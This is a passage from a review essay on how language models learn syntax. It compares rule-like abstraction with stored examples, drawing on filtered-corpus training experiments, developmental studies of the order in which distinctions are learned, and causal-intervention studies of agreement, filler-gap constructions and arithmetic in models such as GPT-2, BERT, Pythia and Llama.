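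The counting baseline, which used the same formula with k at 0.5, has a related problem because real verbs differ greatly in frequency. The estimate for a common verb such as "give" moves away from its starting value much sooner than the estimate for a rare one such as "bequeath," so the two will differ for a while even if the same words follow both verbs. This may partly explain why the dative verbs first moved apart and then came together. When Houghton and Kapatsinski gave their simulated verbs unequal frequencies, single-verb differences came first over a wider range of k, and the order reversed only when k was between about 3 and 5.

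The criticism succeeds against the main argument from order. It also applies to the evidence from nouns, since in a cautious memoriser the probability of "family" after "give" would also rise in step with its probability after "sell". But the simulations do not show that GPT-2 is a memoriser, as Houghton and Kapatsinski say themselves. The simulations also do not explain why relative clauses emerged so much later than the verb classes.

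### Is there a difference to find?

Houghton and Kapatsinski go on to question whether the dispute makes sense for neural networks. In a network, the same weights hold information about both "give" and "sell." "Give" is distinguished from other verbs partly by the recipients that follow it, a property it shares with "sell." A model that learns about "give" therefore also learns about its class, and there may be no separate class knowledge to find.

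This is a fair warning against treating the two as separate stores, but knowledge that is mixed together in the weights can still have measurable parts. We can measure how much a model's expectations after "give" depend on sentences with "give" and how much on sentences with other verbs. Other verbs would have no effect on a pure memoriser's expectations, while a learner that treats all datives alike would rely on sentences with "sell" as much as on sentences with "give." Kapatsinski's own work on GPT-2 measures something very similar.

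Kapatsinski (2026), in *Transformers perform adaptive partial pooling*, starts from a statistical method for making estimates about groups. If you have only one observation of a rare verb, it is sensible to rely partly on similar verbs. Partial pooling combines both sources:

estimate = w × (average for this case) + (1 − w) × (average for its group)

w = (n / a) / (n / a + 1 / b)

Here n is the number of observations of this case, a is how much those observations vary, and b is how much the cases in the group differ from one another. If a and b are equal, the case's own data get half the weight after one observation and 90% after nine. If the cases in the group behave alike, b is small and the group counts for more.

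Kapatsinski trained GPT-2 further on an artificial language to test whether its predictions follow the same pattern. Each string consisted of one of 110 new tokens, then X or Y, then A or B. Some of the new tokens occurred only before X and the rest only before Y. The chance of A depended partly on whether X or Y came before it and partly on which new token began the string. After one pass through the 1,000 strings, the model distinguished X from Y but treated all the strings with X alike. By the twentieth pass, it also distinguished the individual tokens before X.

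The model relied more on the group when a token was rare, when the group's tokens behaved alike, and when the group had many members (an effect of type frequency). The model's predictions were closest to the true probabilities after 11 passes. After that, it relied too much on the few examples of each rare token. Kapatsinski suspects that large language models, which train on enormous amounts of text, also rely more than people do on specific rare contexts.

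The result clearly shows a transformer learning about groups before their members, but in an easy case. X and Y were visible in every string and far more common than most of the tokens before them, so the model may simply have learned about common cues before rare ones. English, by contrast, does not label "give" as a dative verb.

Houghton and Kapatsinski use this study to explain why GPT-2 might resemble a cautious memoriser, since pooling also reduces the effect of single observations. They add that pooling is not itself evidence of abstraction, which is hard to accept without qualification. Pooling uses information from one case to predict another, whereas no information passes between verbs in their simulations. If GPT-2 pools evidence across dative verbs, it has learned something that holds for the class, even if that knowledge is graded and is not stored in a separate part of the network.

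### Why a network might learn broad distinctions first

There is a mathematical reason to expect networks with several layers to learn large classes first. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, analysed a simple network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. Its layers only multiply and add, which makes its course of learning possible to calculate exactly. The difference between animals and plants affects more of the data than the difference between birds and fish, so it is a stronger distinction. A network with two layers of weights learns a distinction of strength s in roughly this time:

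time = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

The constant τ depends on the learning rate, and ε is the small value from which the network starts. If one distinction is twice as strong as another, the network learns it in about half the time. It learns each distinction in a fairly sudden step, with little apparent progress beforehand. A network with only one layer of weights instead learns all distinctions gradually and together, and at any moment it has learned the same fraction of each.

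The one-layer network therefore learns like the smooth memoriser in Houghton and Kapatsinski's simulations, which only appears to learn classes first, whereas the two-layer network does learn them first. Researchers could apply this distinction to the existing GPT-2 results by expressing each divergence as a share of its final size. If the differences between classes reached half their final size well before the differences within classes did, that would be evidence that GPT-2 learns classes first, and it would not depend on a threshold.

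GPT-2 is much more complicated than the networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed. Their theory shows that a learner with no innate categories can go from the general to the particular, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 learns verbs this way.

### Nouns, adjectives and displaced phrases

In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints from the training of several BERT models with sentences like "The dog is happy." They trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a word was a noun or an adjective. Then they replaced the noun and the adjective with random numbers, which is like using the sentence "The gluck is wug." Early in training, the classifier could often still tell which was which from their positions in the sentence. By the end of training, its accuracy was no better than chance.

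They also swapped real words, as in "The happy is dog." As training went on, the models relied less on position and more on each word's usual class, so they increasingly treated "happy" as an adjective even where a noun should be. The benefit of context faded sooner for common words than for rare ones.

A model could pass the early test by learning what goes into the slots of "The ___ is ___", without a category of noun that works everywhere. This frame is an item-based pattern in Tomasello's sense, so the results may not show that general knowledge comes before knowledge of single words, even though they seem to.

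Misra and Kim found that a fully trained BERT could still use a new word as a noun, despite the late failure, if the word's numbers lay near those of familiar nouns. BERT seems to come to depend on a word's numbers lying near those of familiar words, and random numbers usually don't. Misra and Kim took their result as support for a position between stored examples and abstractions. However, they tested only a fully trained model, so we can't tell from their study whether BERT knew single nouns before it had a region for nouns in general.

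Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found less clear evidence that models learn whole classes first. They studied a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, trained on 100 million words of the kind children might encounter. They compared questions like "Who did the teacher like?" with a much rarer pattern, "The author, the teacher liked." In both, a phrase appears at the front of the sentence instead of after the verb. At 19 training checkpoints, they looked for an internal signal that marked the displaced phrase, copied it from one sentence into another, and measured how much the model's prediction changed.

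| Signal learned from | Tested on | Effect after 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| questions | questions | 10.6 |
| the rare pattern | the rare pattern | 9.8 |
| the rare pattern | questions | 7.8 |
| questions | the rare pattern | 6.2 |

Desai and Nair count effects above 8 as strong and those near 0 as absent. The signal carried over between the two patterns, so the model used something common to both, but it worked better within each pattern. It also worked better when the displaced phrases in the two sentences both referred to people or both referred to things. The effects were close to 0 after a million words of training, around 3 after 10 million, and strong only after about 50 million.

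They suggest that models may begin with knowledge tied to particular items and constructions, and generalise only later. Their results do not establish that order, because the effects within and across patterns grew together. The study also compared two constructions, not single verbs with classes of verbs, so it does not directly contradict Jian and Manning.

Even if we knew the order in which language models learn single verbs and whole classes, we would not know the order in which children do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026), a review, found that researchers disagree on what training text is realistic for a child, and found no consistent benefit from using child-directed speech. It concludes that language models and infants learn syntax on different principles, though it still supports using the models in research.

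### An experiment that could decide

A decisive test would measure whether sentences with one verb change what a model expects after another, and when. Researchers could train small models from scratch on three versions of the same text that differ only in who gives, sells or offers things "to the museum":

| Version | Sentences with "museum" as the recipient |
|---|---|
| A | many with "sell," "offer" and similar verbs, but none with "give" |
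| B | none |
| C | as many as in A, but all with "give" |

"Museum" should be equally common in all three versions, which the researchers could ensure by adding sentences where it is not a recipient. At each checkpoint, they would measure the probability the model assigns to "museum" after "gave the painting to the."

A pure memoriser would do no better trained on version A than on B, because "museum" never follows "give" in A. If a model learns single verbs first and classes later, C should pull ahead of B early in training, and A should do so only much later. If it learns classes first, A and C should pull ahead of B together, because at that stage the model would learn as much about "give" from a sentence with "sell" as from one with "give" itself. C should then pull ahead of A as the model learns what is particular to each verb.

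Both effects would be on the same scale, which would avoid comparing a relative test with an absolute one. The researchers would also have to measure the probability of "museum" after "went to the." If that probability rose just as much, the model would have learned only that "museum" often follows "to the," and nothing about verbs like "give."

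## What do language models do with sentence patterns missing from their training text?

As in the experiment with "museum", researchers have controlled a model's training text, this time by removing every example of a sentence pattern and training new models on the rest. If a new model still assigns higher probability to correct examples of the missing pattern than to incorrect ones, it must have learned something relevant from other sentences. Linguists call such sentences indirect evidence.

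Some of these experiments leave a familiar word out of a familiar pattern, so that the training text contains "insult" and many passives but never "was insulted." Others leave out a combination of familiar parts, so that the text might contain "She bought a sketch of lights" but no sentence that begins with "A sketch of lights." The most demanding ones leave out a pattern that breaks the language's usual rules, such as "a beautiful five days," in which "a" goes with a plural noun. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) applies the method to rules that generative linguists consider unlearnable from experience alone.

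### Familiar words and parts in new places

In *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) started with about 80 million words of English Wikipedia. They wrote 15 filters, each for a different pattern, and trained 160 small networks. Half were transformers and half were LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time. Each test was a pair of sentences, only one of them grammatical. A network passed if it gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

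Removing a pattern lowered accuracy on it by about five percentage points on average, to 69% for the transformers. They lost roughly a fifth of their advantage over guessing. But the size of the loss varied a lot from pattern to pattern, as these results for the transformers show (some rows average several tests):

| Missing from the training text | Example of the test | Full text | Filtered text |
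|---|---|---|---|
| The tested nouns right after "this," "that," "these" or "those" | "that grocery store," not "that grocery stores" | 87% | 86% |
| The tested nouns as subjects | "The dress crumples," not "The dresses crumples" | 86% | 80% |
| The tested verbs in the passive | "are insulted by Tina," not "are smiled by Tina" | 71% | 61% |
| Any adjective between "those" and a noun | "those lucky guys," not "those lucky guy" | 81% | 75% |
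| Subjects like "a sketch of lights" | "A sketch of lights doesn't appear," not "don't appear" | 82% | 74% |
| "Ever" and similar words after "only" | "Only Bill would ever complain," not "Even Bill would ever complain" | 92% | 63% |

The transformers handled familiar nouns in new positions well and familiar verbs in the passive less well. Most new combinations of parts also lowered their scores only slightly, but "ever" after "only" was an exception. English speakers use "ever" after "not," in questions and after "only," and training on the first two uses evidently did little to help the transformers with the third. The LSTMs' scores fell by just seven points on that pattern, but by 23 on subjects like "a sketch of lights." How well a network generalises therefore depends on its design as well as on the pattern.

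Accuracy can also stay the same when a network learns a contrast less well. Both kinds of network always gave "Ann thinks that she looks like Sue" a higher probability than the version with "herself," even when the filter had removed such sentences from the training text. But the average gap between the two log probabilities fell from 8.3 to less than 5. The gap after training on the full text was so large that it could shrink this much without affecting accuracy.

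Every word in these tests also appeared in other training sentences, which may have helped the models a great deal. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) describes a less successful experiment, in which Miyu Oba and colleagues added sentences with invented words to a training text. Models could learn which pronoun goes with an invented word, here written "dax," from "Dax loves herself," but not from "Dax helping the child loves herself." They learned much less from a few indirect examples of a new word than from the many ordinary sentences that contain "dress" or "insult."

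### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days," but also accept "a beautiful five days in Texas." Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied this pattern in 100 million words of text, about as much as a person hears while growing up. They found it in 2,448 sentences, or 0.02% of the total. They removed these sentences and repeated others to keep the amount of text the same.

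To pass an item, a model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days," "beautiful five days," "a five days" and "a beautiful days." A model that guessed would do this 6.25% of the time (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). Since the versions differ in length and wording, Misra and Mahowald used a score that allows for both:

score = (1 / length of phrase) × log(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone)

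Models trained on the full text passed 70% of the 2,027 items, none of which appeared in that text. Models trained without any examples of the pattern passed 47%. Llama 2, a much larger model, passed 83%, and programs that only count sequences of two or four words passed none.

Misra and Mahowald also trained models on text in which they had scrambled every phrase like "a beautiful five days" into an order like "five beautiful a days." These models passed only 37% of the items for the scrambled pattern, although it appeared more than 2,000 times in their training text. They passed about 43% of the items for the real pattern, which never appeared there, so they must have learned something about it from other English phrases.

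The models also learned some restrictions on which words fit the pattern. People dislike "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil separately. The models gave such phrases lower scores whether or not their training text included examples of the pattern.

The search may have missed some examples. Misra and Mahowald thought 300 was a generous upper limit for the number missed, so they trained further models on text with 300 scrambled phrases in place of real ones. This made almost no difference to the results, so a few hundred missed examples are unlikely to explain the 47%.

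### Is this analogy or abstraction?

To find out what had prepared the models, Misra and Mahowald removed other phrases along with the pattern itself:

| Also removed | Example | Number removed | Effect on the score of "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pattern after "the" and similar words | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 | almost none |
| "A few," "a couple," "a dozen" with plural nouns | "a few plums" | 55,373 | large drop |
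| These, plus amounts treated as singular | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 | large drop |
| Enough text to make adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" | | 571,874 | large drop |

Removing an equally large random part of the text did less harm, so the drops were not due only to less varied training text.

A learner that copied the most similar phrase should have relied on "the beautiful five days," since it would only have to replace "the" with "a." Yet removing such phrases from the training text made little difference, perhaps because they were fairly rare. How often different kinds of words follow "a" mattered much more. Adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do, which favours "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days." This also affected a program that counted four-word sequences, so this part of the pattern can be learned without abstraction.

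"6 months is a long time" is more interesting because it has almost nothing in common with "a beautiful five days" except that both treat a plural amount as one thing. A learner that generalises from one to the other has used that abstract similarity. However, Misra and Mahowald removed sentences like this together with phrases like "a few plums," which made up most of what they removed, so we can't tell how much the sentences contributed on their own.

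In another experiment, the training text included only half of the 2,448 examples. The models gave new examples higher scores when the adjectives and nouns in that half varied more, but variety in the numbers made little difference. Usage-based theorists predict the same effect of type frequency in children.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for the phrases that might matter, which Misra and Mahowald had to guess. They used the 15 patterns that Patil and colleagues had studied. For every training sentence, they estimated how a model's preference for the grammatical test sentences would change if that sentence counted slightly more in training. Among the sentences that didn't contain the pattern, they took the 60,000 most influential, about 2.5% of the text, and retrained the model without them.

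Accuracy fell for all 15 patterns, by 3 to 44 points more (median about 12) than after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The training text still contained the pattern itself, so models use indirect evidence even when they have direct examples.

The influential sentences resembled the pattern more in structure than in wording. One test measures whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" in a sentence that begins "A lot of patients who can sell some couch." One influential sentence for this test was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." Apart from "themselves," the two sentences share mainly a plural subject with another noun inside it. Across the patterns that Dai and colleagues could measure, influential sentences met the pattern's structural conditions at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences. Removing the 60,000 sentences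 with the most similar vocabulary did less damage.

These results fit a mixture of analogy and abstraction. Models learn a missing pattern from sentences that resemble it, but many of the useful resemblances are structural, and a learner that compared only words would miss them. The evidence does not show that the models represent this structure as a rule. The largest drops were mostly in patterns that the models had barely learned. For those patterns, removing text may only have changed how the models responded to the odd vocabulary of the tests.

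### Learning the form of "let alone" but not its meaning

A model can prefer the right word order in sentences with "let alone" without understanding what the phrase means. If you say "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black sunglasses," you imply that the black ones cost more. Grammatically, "let alone" works partly like "and," but with more restrictions. For instance, it usually needs a negative, so "Max could lift the red box let alone the blue box" sounds wrong.

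Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Let Alone*, trained models on the same 100 million words that Misra and Mahowald had used, in which "let alone" occurs fewer than 300 times. They tested three grammatical restrictions by changing a sentence in a way that should reduce its acceptability more with "let alone" than with "and." To test meaning, they added a second sentence about which item was heavier or more expensive and checked whether the model preferred the version that fitted the first sentence. A model had to be right with the items' colours in both orders, so guessing would give 25%.

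| Removed from the training text | Cannot join full sentences | Cannot follow "It is" in "It is … that" | Needs a negative | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.1% | 96.5% | 98.6% | 4.9% |
| "Let alone," "much less," "never mind," "not to mention" | 97.6% | 93.7% | 91.9% | 9.3% |
| These, plus "more than" and "less than" | 92.1% | 88.9% | 84.9% | 11.2% |
| Every sentence with the word "let" | 0.0% | 5.9% | 71.8% | 1.8% |
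| Every sentence with the word "alone" | 0.0% | 5.0% | 85.5% | 3.8% |

The models learned the restrictions almost perfectly, even when their training text contained neither "let alone" nor the phrases most closely related to it. However, the text had to include "let" and "alone" separately. This may mean that the models inferred how the phrase behaves from its two words, but a model has little basis for judging any word missing from its training text.

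The high scores without "let alone" call for some caution. Scivetti and colleagues included two changes that English allows, such as "I couldn't lift the blue crate let alone you the red crate." A model that has learned the construction should not rate these as worse with "let alone," so it should score near 25%. Models trained without the four related phrases scored 58% on the change in this example. Some of their success may therefore come from a general tendency to rate complicated sentences as worse when they contain "let alone."

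The small models scored below 25% on meaning, probably because many of them favoured one colour regardless of the first sentence, and so got one order right and the other wrong. GPT-4.1 was right 94% of the time when asked directly, so a large model can do the task.

The small models may have failed partly because the test was unnatural. Nothing about a red crate suggests it is heavier than a green one. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 models on more natural items, such as "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one." Several models with fewer than 400 million weights showed that they had learned the meaning, but every model trained on a human-scale amount of text still failed. Models whose training the researchers could follow learned the form first and the meaning much later.

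An artificial-language experiment suggests why models might learn a construction's form before its meaning. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made up two three-word patterns that used the same classes of word in different orders. Each pattern occurred with its own class of words elsewhere in the sentence, so a model could tell these two classes apart only by treating the whole pattern as a unit. A small model distinguished the building blocks of the patterns after 4,000 training steps and the two surrounding classes after about 39,000. If a model learns what a construction means from the words around it, it must first recognise the construction.

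Small text-only models learn meaning late, which is a problem for using them to test the usage-based theory that children learn form and meaning together.

### Is a counterfeit scarf still a scarf?

Speakers can also interpret new combinations of familiar words. Most people would say that a counterfeit watch is still a watch but a fake crowd may not be a crowd. To decide whether a counterfeit scarf is a scarf, someone could combine the meanings of "counterfeit" and "scarf," which linguists call composition, or reason by analogy from counterfeit watches and purses.

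Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, tried to separate the two. They used ratings from an earlier study in which people judged 798 adjective-noun pairs on a five-point scale, with about 12 ratings per pair. 180 of the pairs never occurred in a large collection of web text. Ross and her colleagues built a model that stored people's ratings for 279 common pairs and predicted ratings for the others from up to five similar pairs.

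They compared predicted and actual ratings by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as Jian and Manning did for verbs, but on a scale that runs up to 1:

| Source of the ratings | Divergence from people's original ratings |
|---|---|
| Random samples of the original ratings | 0.05 |
| Llama 3 70B, unseen pairs | 0.17 |
| Best analogy model, unseen pairs | 0.25 |

The analogy model made a large error on "homemade money," with a divergence of 0.81. In nearly all of its examples with "homemade," the noun still applied, so it predicted that homemade money is money. Most people disagree, because money has to come from a government. The analogy model's errors explained only about 12% of the variation in Llama's errors, so Llama was not simply using the same analogies with a better store of examples.

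In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues asked 143 people to judge 96 of the pairs by analogy. Participants could think of an analogy only 56% of the time, and nobody found one for "fake impression." Analogies also misled people about "homemade money," because they thought of things like homemade cookies. People who could judge however they liked had answered differently, so they probably had not relied on such analogies.

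Ross and her colleagues conclude that neither people nor Llama relies on analogy alone, but their evidence is stronger for people than for Llama. Their analogy model had only one pair with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant," while Llama was trained on an enormous amount of text, so part of the gap between them may come from the examples available to each. People told to use analogies also came quite close to the original ratings for unseen pairs. Their divergence of 0.14 was slightly better than Llama's 0.17, though it was measured on fewer pairs, which the researchers had chosen because people agreed about them. Llama 3, a 2024 model, handled most new pairs reasonably well, though we don't know how.

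### Tests that demand a rule

Older tests of new combinations used artificial tasks in which a rule always gives the right answer. In SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in 2018, a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. In one version, the training examples include many commands with "walk" and "run" but show "jump" only by itself. Networks trained on them got only about 1% of commands like "jump twice" right. These networks started from random weights and learned only from SCAN's examples, so they had no evidence that a word shown only by itself could go wherever "walk" goes.

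COGS, by Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen (2020), tests how well a network translates English sentences into logical notation. For example, a network trained on "Jane gave the cake to John" might have to translate "Jane gave John the cake." Early networks did poorly on this test too.

Researchers have since largely overcome these failures. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave 14 worked examples to a version of GPT-3 and had it break each SCAN command into simpler ones. The model got at least 99% of the commands right. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a small network on a long series of tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, so memorising them didn't help. On both SCAN and COGS, the network made very few errors with new words in familiar patterns, but it still failed on COGS sentences with unfamiliar structures. Current models also write long computer programs that work,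 which requires applying familiar operations to new names. The 2018 and 2020 results came from small networks with narrow training, so they don't show what models can do now.

Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, object to such tests for a different reason. They argue that natural language is a huge network of constructions whose slots have their own restrictions, and that a strict rule is at most a special case. "Twice" means two times in "jump twice," but to "think twice" is to hesitate. Someone who has learned "tell him the problem" should not conclude that "explain him the problem" is acceptable. The slot in "___ ago" usually takes a period of time, but people also understand "three rest stops ago." A model that always followed strict rules would therefore use English less well than people do.

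They also cite evidence that training on more computer code improves models on logic and mathematics but makes them worse at some tasks with ordinary English. If so, a model that scores high on a test like SCAN has not necessarily become better at language.

The objection is convincing for COGS sentences that speakers would avoid, but less so for SCAN, whose commands belong to an invented language in which "twice" always means the same thing. Weissweiler and colleagues grant that the rule was appropriate there. Researchers could also use their argument to excuse any failure, unless they check that people depart from the rule in the same cases. People largely agree that "homemade money" is not money, so a model that classifies it as money is wrong even though it followed the general pattern.

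## What does the inside of a language model show about rules and stored examples?

After "I know who the man liked" a language model predicts a full stop, but after "I know that the man liked" it predicts a word like "him." It may have a general way of tracking displaced words like "who," or it may have learned separately what tends to follow "know who," "wonder who" and "the boy who." Both could lead to the same predictions, so researchers also look for the mechanism inside the model.

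Researchers mainly use two methods to study rules and stored examples in language models. In a causal intervention, they change something inside the model while it processes a sentence and see whether its output changes. This is better evidence than a correlation, because a number inside the model that rises after plural nouns may have no effect on the output. In influence estimation, they estimate which training documents most affected a particular answer.

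A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it in every layer. Parts called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and small networks called MLPs process each list separately. If the subject is far from the verb, attention heads have to copy information about the subject to the position where the model predicts "is" or "are."

### Singular and plural

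Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found that BERT stores whether a subject is singular or plural as a position along one direction in its internal lists of numbers. Changing that position had predictable effects on how well BERT conjugated the verb. The information starts at the subject and has moved to the verb by the last layer. A rule for agreement would need something like this, because it lets the verb form depend on whether the subject is plural, regardless of which noun it is.

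Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, looked for parts of a model that several grammatical patterns share. They gave seven models 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 English patterns. For each pattern, they picked the 1% of units (single numbers in the lists) whose values differed most between the two kinds of sentence. Setting these units to zero lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units.

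In the models, three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units: agreement between subject and verb, between "these" and its noun, and between "herself" and the person it refers to. They shared only 6% to 8% with patterns that do not involve agreement, and no unit served all 67 patterns. The models therefore seem to have something like a category of agreement but no general-purpose grammar units.

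As a control, Kryvosheieva and her colleagues also replaced nouns and verbs with others that made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, almost as much as some kinds of agreement overlap with each other. Some of the shared units may simply respond to unexpected words, which makes the category look less secure.

### Questions, relative clauses and similar structures

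Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether one mechanism serves many constructions. In "the boy who the man liked", linguists call the displaced phrase "who" a filler and the empty place after "liked" a gap. The study covered seven constructions, including questions, relative clauses like this one, and clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked").

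The method works like this:

1. The researchers run the model on two matched sentences, such as "I know who the man liked" and "I know that the man liked," and save the list of numbers at the same position in each.
2. An automatic procedure searches for a direction along which the two lists differ in a way that matters for the next word.
3. The researchers change the "that" sentence so that its value along this direction matches the value from the "who" sentence. They leave everything else alone:

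new list = old list + (value in "who" sentence − value in "that" sentence) × direction

4. They check whether the model now expects a full stop instead of "him."

They measure the effect as the change in the log odds of the two continuations. If "him" starts out ten times as probable as the full stop, and the full stop ends up ten times as probable as "him", the effect is ln 10 + ln 10, or about 4.6. Desai and Nair found an effect of 10.6 for questions in their small model, which means that the odds shifted by a factor of about 40,000.

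Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald used six constructions to find a direction in the activations of Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion weights, then tested it on the seventh. The direction also worked on that construction, and much better than on subject-verb agreement or on a control that ended in the same words but had no filler. The models had therefore learned something that these constructions share.

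However, the transfer was uneven. A direction learned from sentences with "who" worked less well with "what," even in the same construction, although grammarians usually apply the same rules to both words. A direction learned from short sentences also worked poorly in the middle of longer ones with two clauses, and its effect only partly recovered by the final verb.

Frequency also seemed to matter. Directions from common constructions tended to work in other constructions, and directions from other constructions tended to work in rare ones. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald suggest that a model builds a mechanism for common constructions and reuses it for similar rare ones. But two of the seven constructions did not fit this trend, and neither did Desai and Nair's small model. Until that model had trained for longer, the rare pattern transferred better to questions than questions did to the rare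 pattern.

The researchers say that nobody has settled how systematic a mechanism must be to count as a rule, and that people's use of grammar also varies. These points are fair, but to use them to defend the idea that models have rules, we would need evidence that people treat "who" and "what" differently in the way models do.

### A check with a simpler method

An automatic search for a direction can pick up quirks of the sentences used in the search. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found that directions which worked on familiar vocabulary and sentence templates worked much less well on new ones.

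They also used activation patching, which involves no search. It replaces the whole output of one attention head or MLP with its output from the matched sentence. In a Pythia model with a billion weights, the same three attention heads were particularly important in all seven constructions, whether the vocabulary was familiar or new. When Kumon and Yanaka strengthened these heads' outputs, the model mostly got better at judging sentences with fillers, including types they had not used to find the heads. It also got better at agreement when other phrases stood between subject and verb. The heads may therefore connect distant words more generally.

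This supports the main claim of the 2025 study, though not its exact measurements, and suggests how the shared mechanism develops. In text, embedded questions like "I know who the man liked" are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts like "Who the man liked was the boy." During training, the effect for embedded questions was close to its final strength by step 4,000, while the effect for pseudo-clefts was still growing after step 10,000. If the model had learned one rule for all fillers at once, the two effects should have developed together.

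Kumon and Yanaka found no single mechanism for "any" and "ever." For instance, different parts of the model mattered after "no" than after "if." If models handle each context separately, that may help explain why Patil and colleagues' transformers did so badly on "ever" after "only" when trained without direct examples.

### A general mechanism that depends on particular phrases

English speakers normally cannot move a phrase out of just one of two parts joined by "and," so "What will Selim sell his car and?" sounds wrong. "I know what he hates art and loves" also sounds wrong, but "I know what he looked down and saw" is fine. Boguraev and Mahowald's *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) compared 25 models with people's ratings of 33 such phrases and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.80.

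In three of the models, researchers found a direction using ordinary embedded questions and applied it to the sentences with "and." The more readily a model accepted a phrase, the better the direction worked. The models seem to use their general mechanism for these sentences too, but certain verb phrases weaken it to varying degrees.

Despite this dependence on words, the models' knowledge is more general than a list of phrases and more flexible than a strict ban. Boguraev and Mahowald found a second direction that separates good phrases from bad ones, and it also worked on phrases they had left out of the search. In GPT-2, it seemed to distinguish "and" in sequences of actions, such as "crept up and stolen," from "and" in lists, such as "books and papers." The direction might partly reflect something simpler, such as whether the first verb has an object, but it would still generalise beyond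 the phrases used to find it.

### The same mechanism in different languages

If a mechanism is tied to particular words, it should not work in another language. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) tested this in four models and fifteen languages in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*. They studied subject-verb agreement, the choice between "he" and "she," and embedded questions, although not every language has all of these patterns. A direction that controlled a pattern in one language usually had some effect on it in others, even between languages with different scripts.

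The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. For agreement and embedded questions, it also remained when the researchers changed the words the model had to choose between. In the one model whose training data they could examine, the amount of text in a language predicted transfer well for "he" and "she" but only weakly for the other patterns. This comparison covered at most 13 languages, so it is only suggestive.

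Kryvosheieva and colleagues found much less sharing when they looked at single units. In one multilingual model, English agreement patterns shared 10% of their units with Russian ones and 2% with Chinese ones. The two results are compatible because a direction can be spread over thousands of units without standing out in any one of them.

### How models add numbers

Addition makes a useful contrast because everyone agrees what the rule is. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, trained GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they held out sums at random, the model got all of them right. Then they held out a block of 441 sums around 50 + 50, leaving more than 95% of the sums for training. The model still got sums near the edge of the block right but failed on those in the middle, where it had seen no similar sums. With a block half as wide, it made no mistakes.

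If the model had learned to add, its accuracy should not have depended on which sums were missing from the training data. Hu and colleagues call its behaviour case-based reasoning, meaning that it depends on similar examples in that data. They don't claim that the model looks those examples up.

Hu and colleagues also trained the model to write out each step, digit by digit. It then got 42 + 43 right but failed on 47 + 48, because no training example had included the step 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. They count this as case-based too. But their definition allows a rule-based learner to memorise a small set of basic steps, and there are only 200 ways to add two digits with or without a carry. The model seems to have learned a procedure with some of its steps missing.

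Models could also follow a rule they were given. Hu and colleagues put a program for addition in the input and trained GPT-3.5 to quote each line of the program when using it. After training on 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, the model added 12-digit numbers with over 95% accuracy.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked inside models that had learned arithmetic from ordinary text. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each of the later MLPs were enough to explain most correct answers. Many responded to a simple pattern. For "226 − 68," one unit responded because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range slightly more probable. Others responded to different patterns, such as an even first number, and together the units made 158 the most probable answer.

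Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics." When they switched off the units for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other sums. In a Pythia model, they found the same kind of mechanism at the earliest training stage they examined, so it had apparently not replaced an earlier mechanism.

A unit that responds to any subtraction with an answer between 150 and 180 covers thousands of problems, so it is not a stored example. It is closer to one of the narrow rules in Albright and Hayes's model of the past tense. However, their model uses only the best rule for each outcome, while Llama adds up many weak ones.

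These 2024 results come from older models, and Llama 3 answered in one step. It also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single token, which makes it hard to add digit by digit as people do. The results show that a transformer can get sums right without one general procedure, but newer models may work differently.

### Which documents lie behind an answer?

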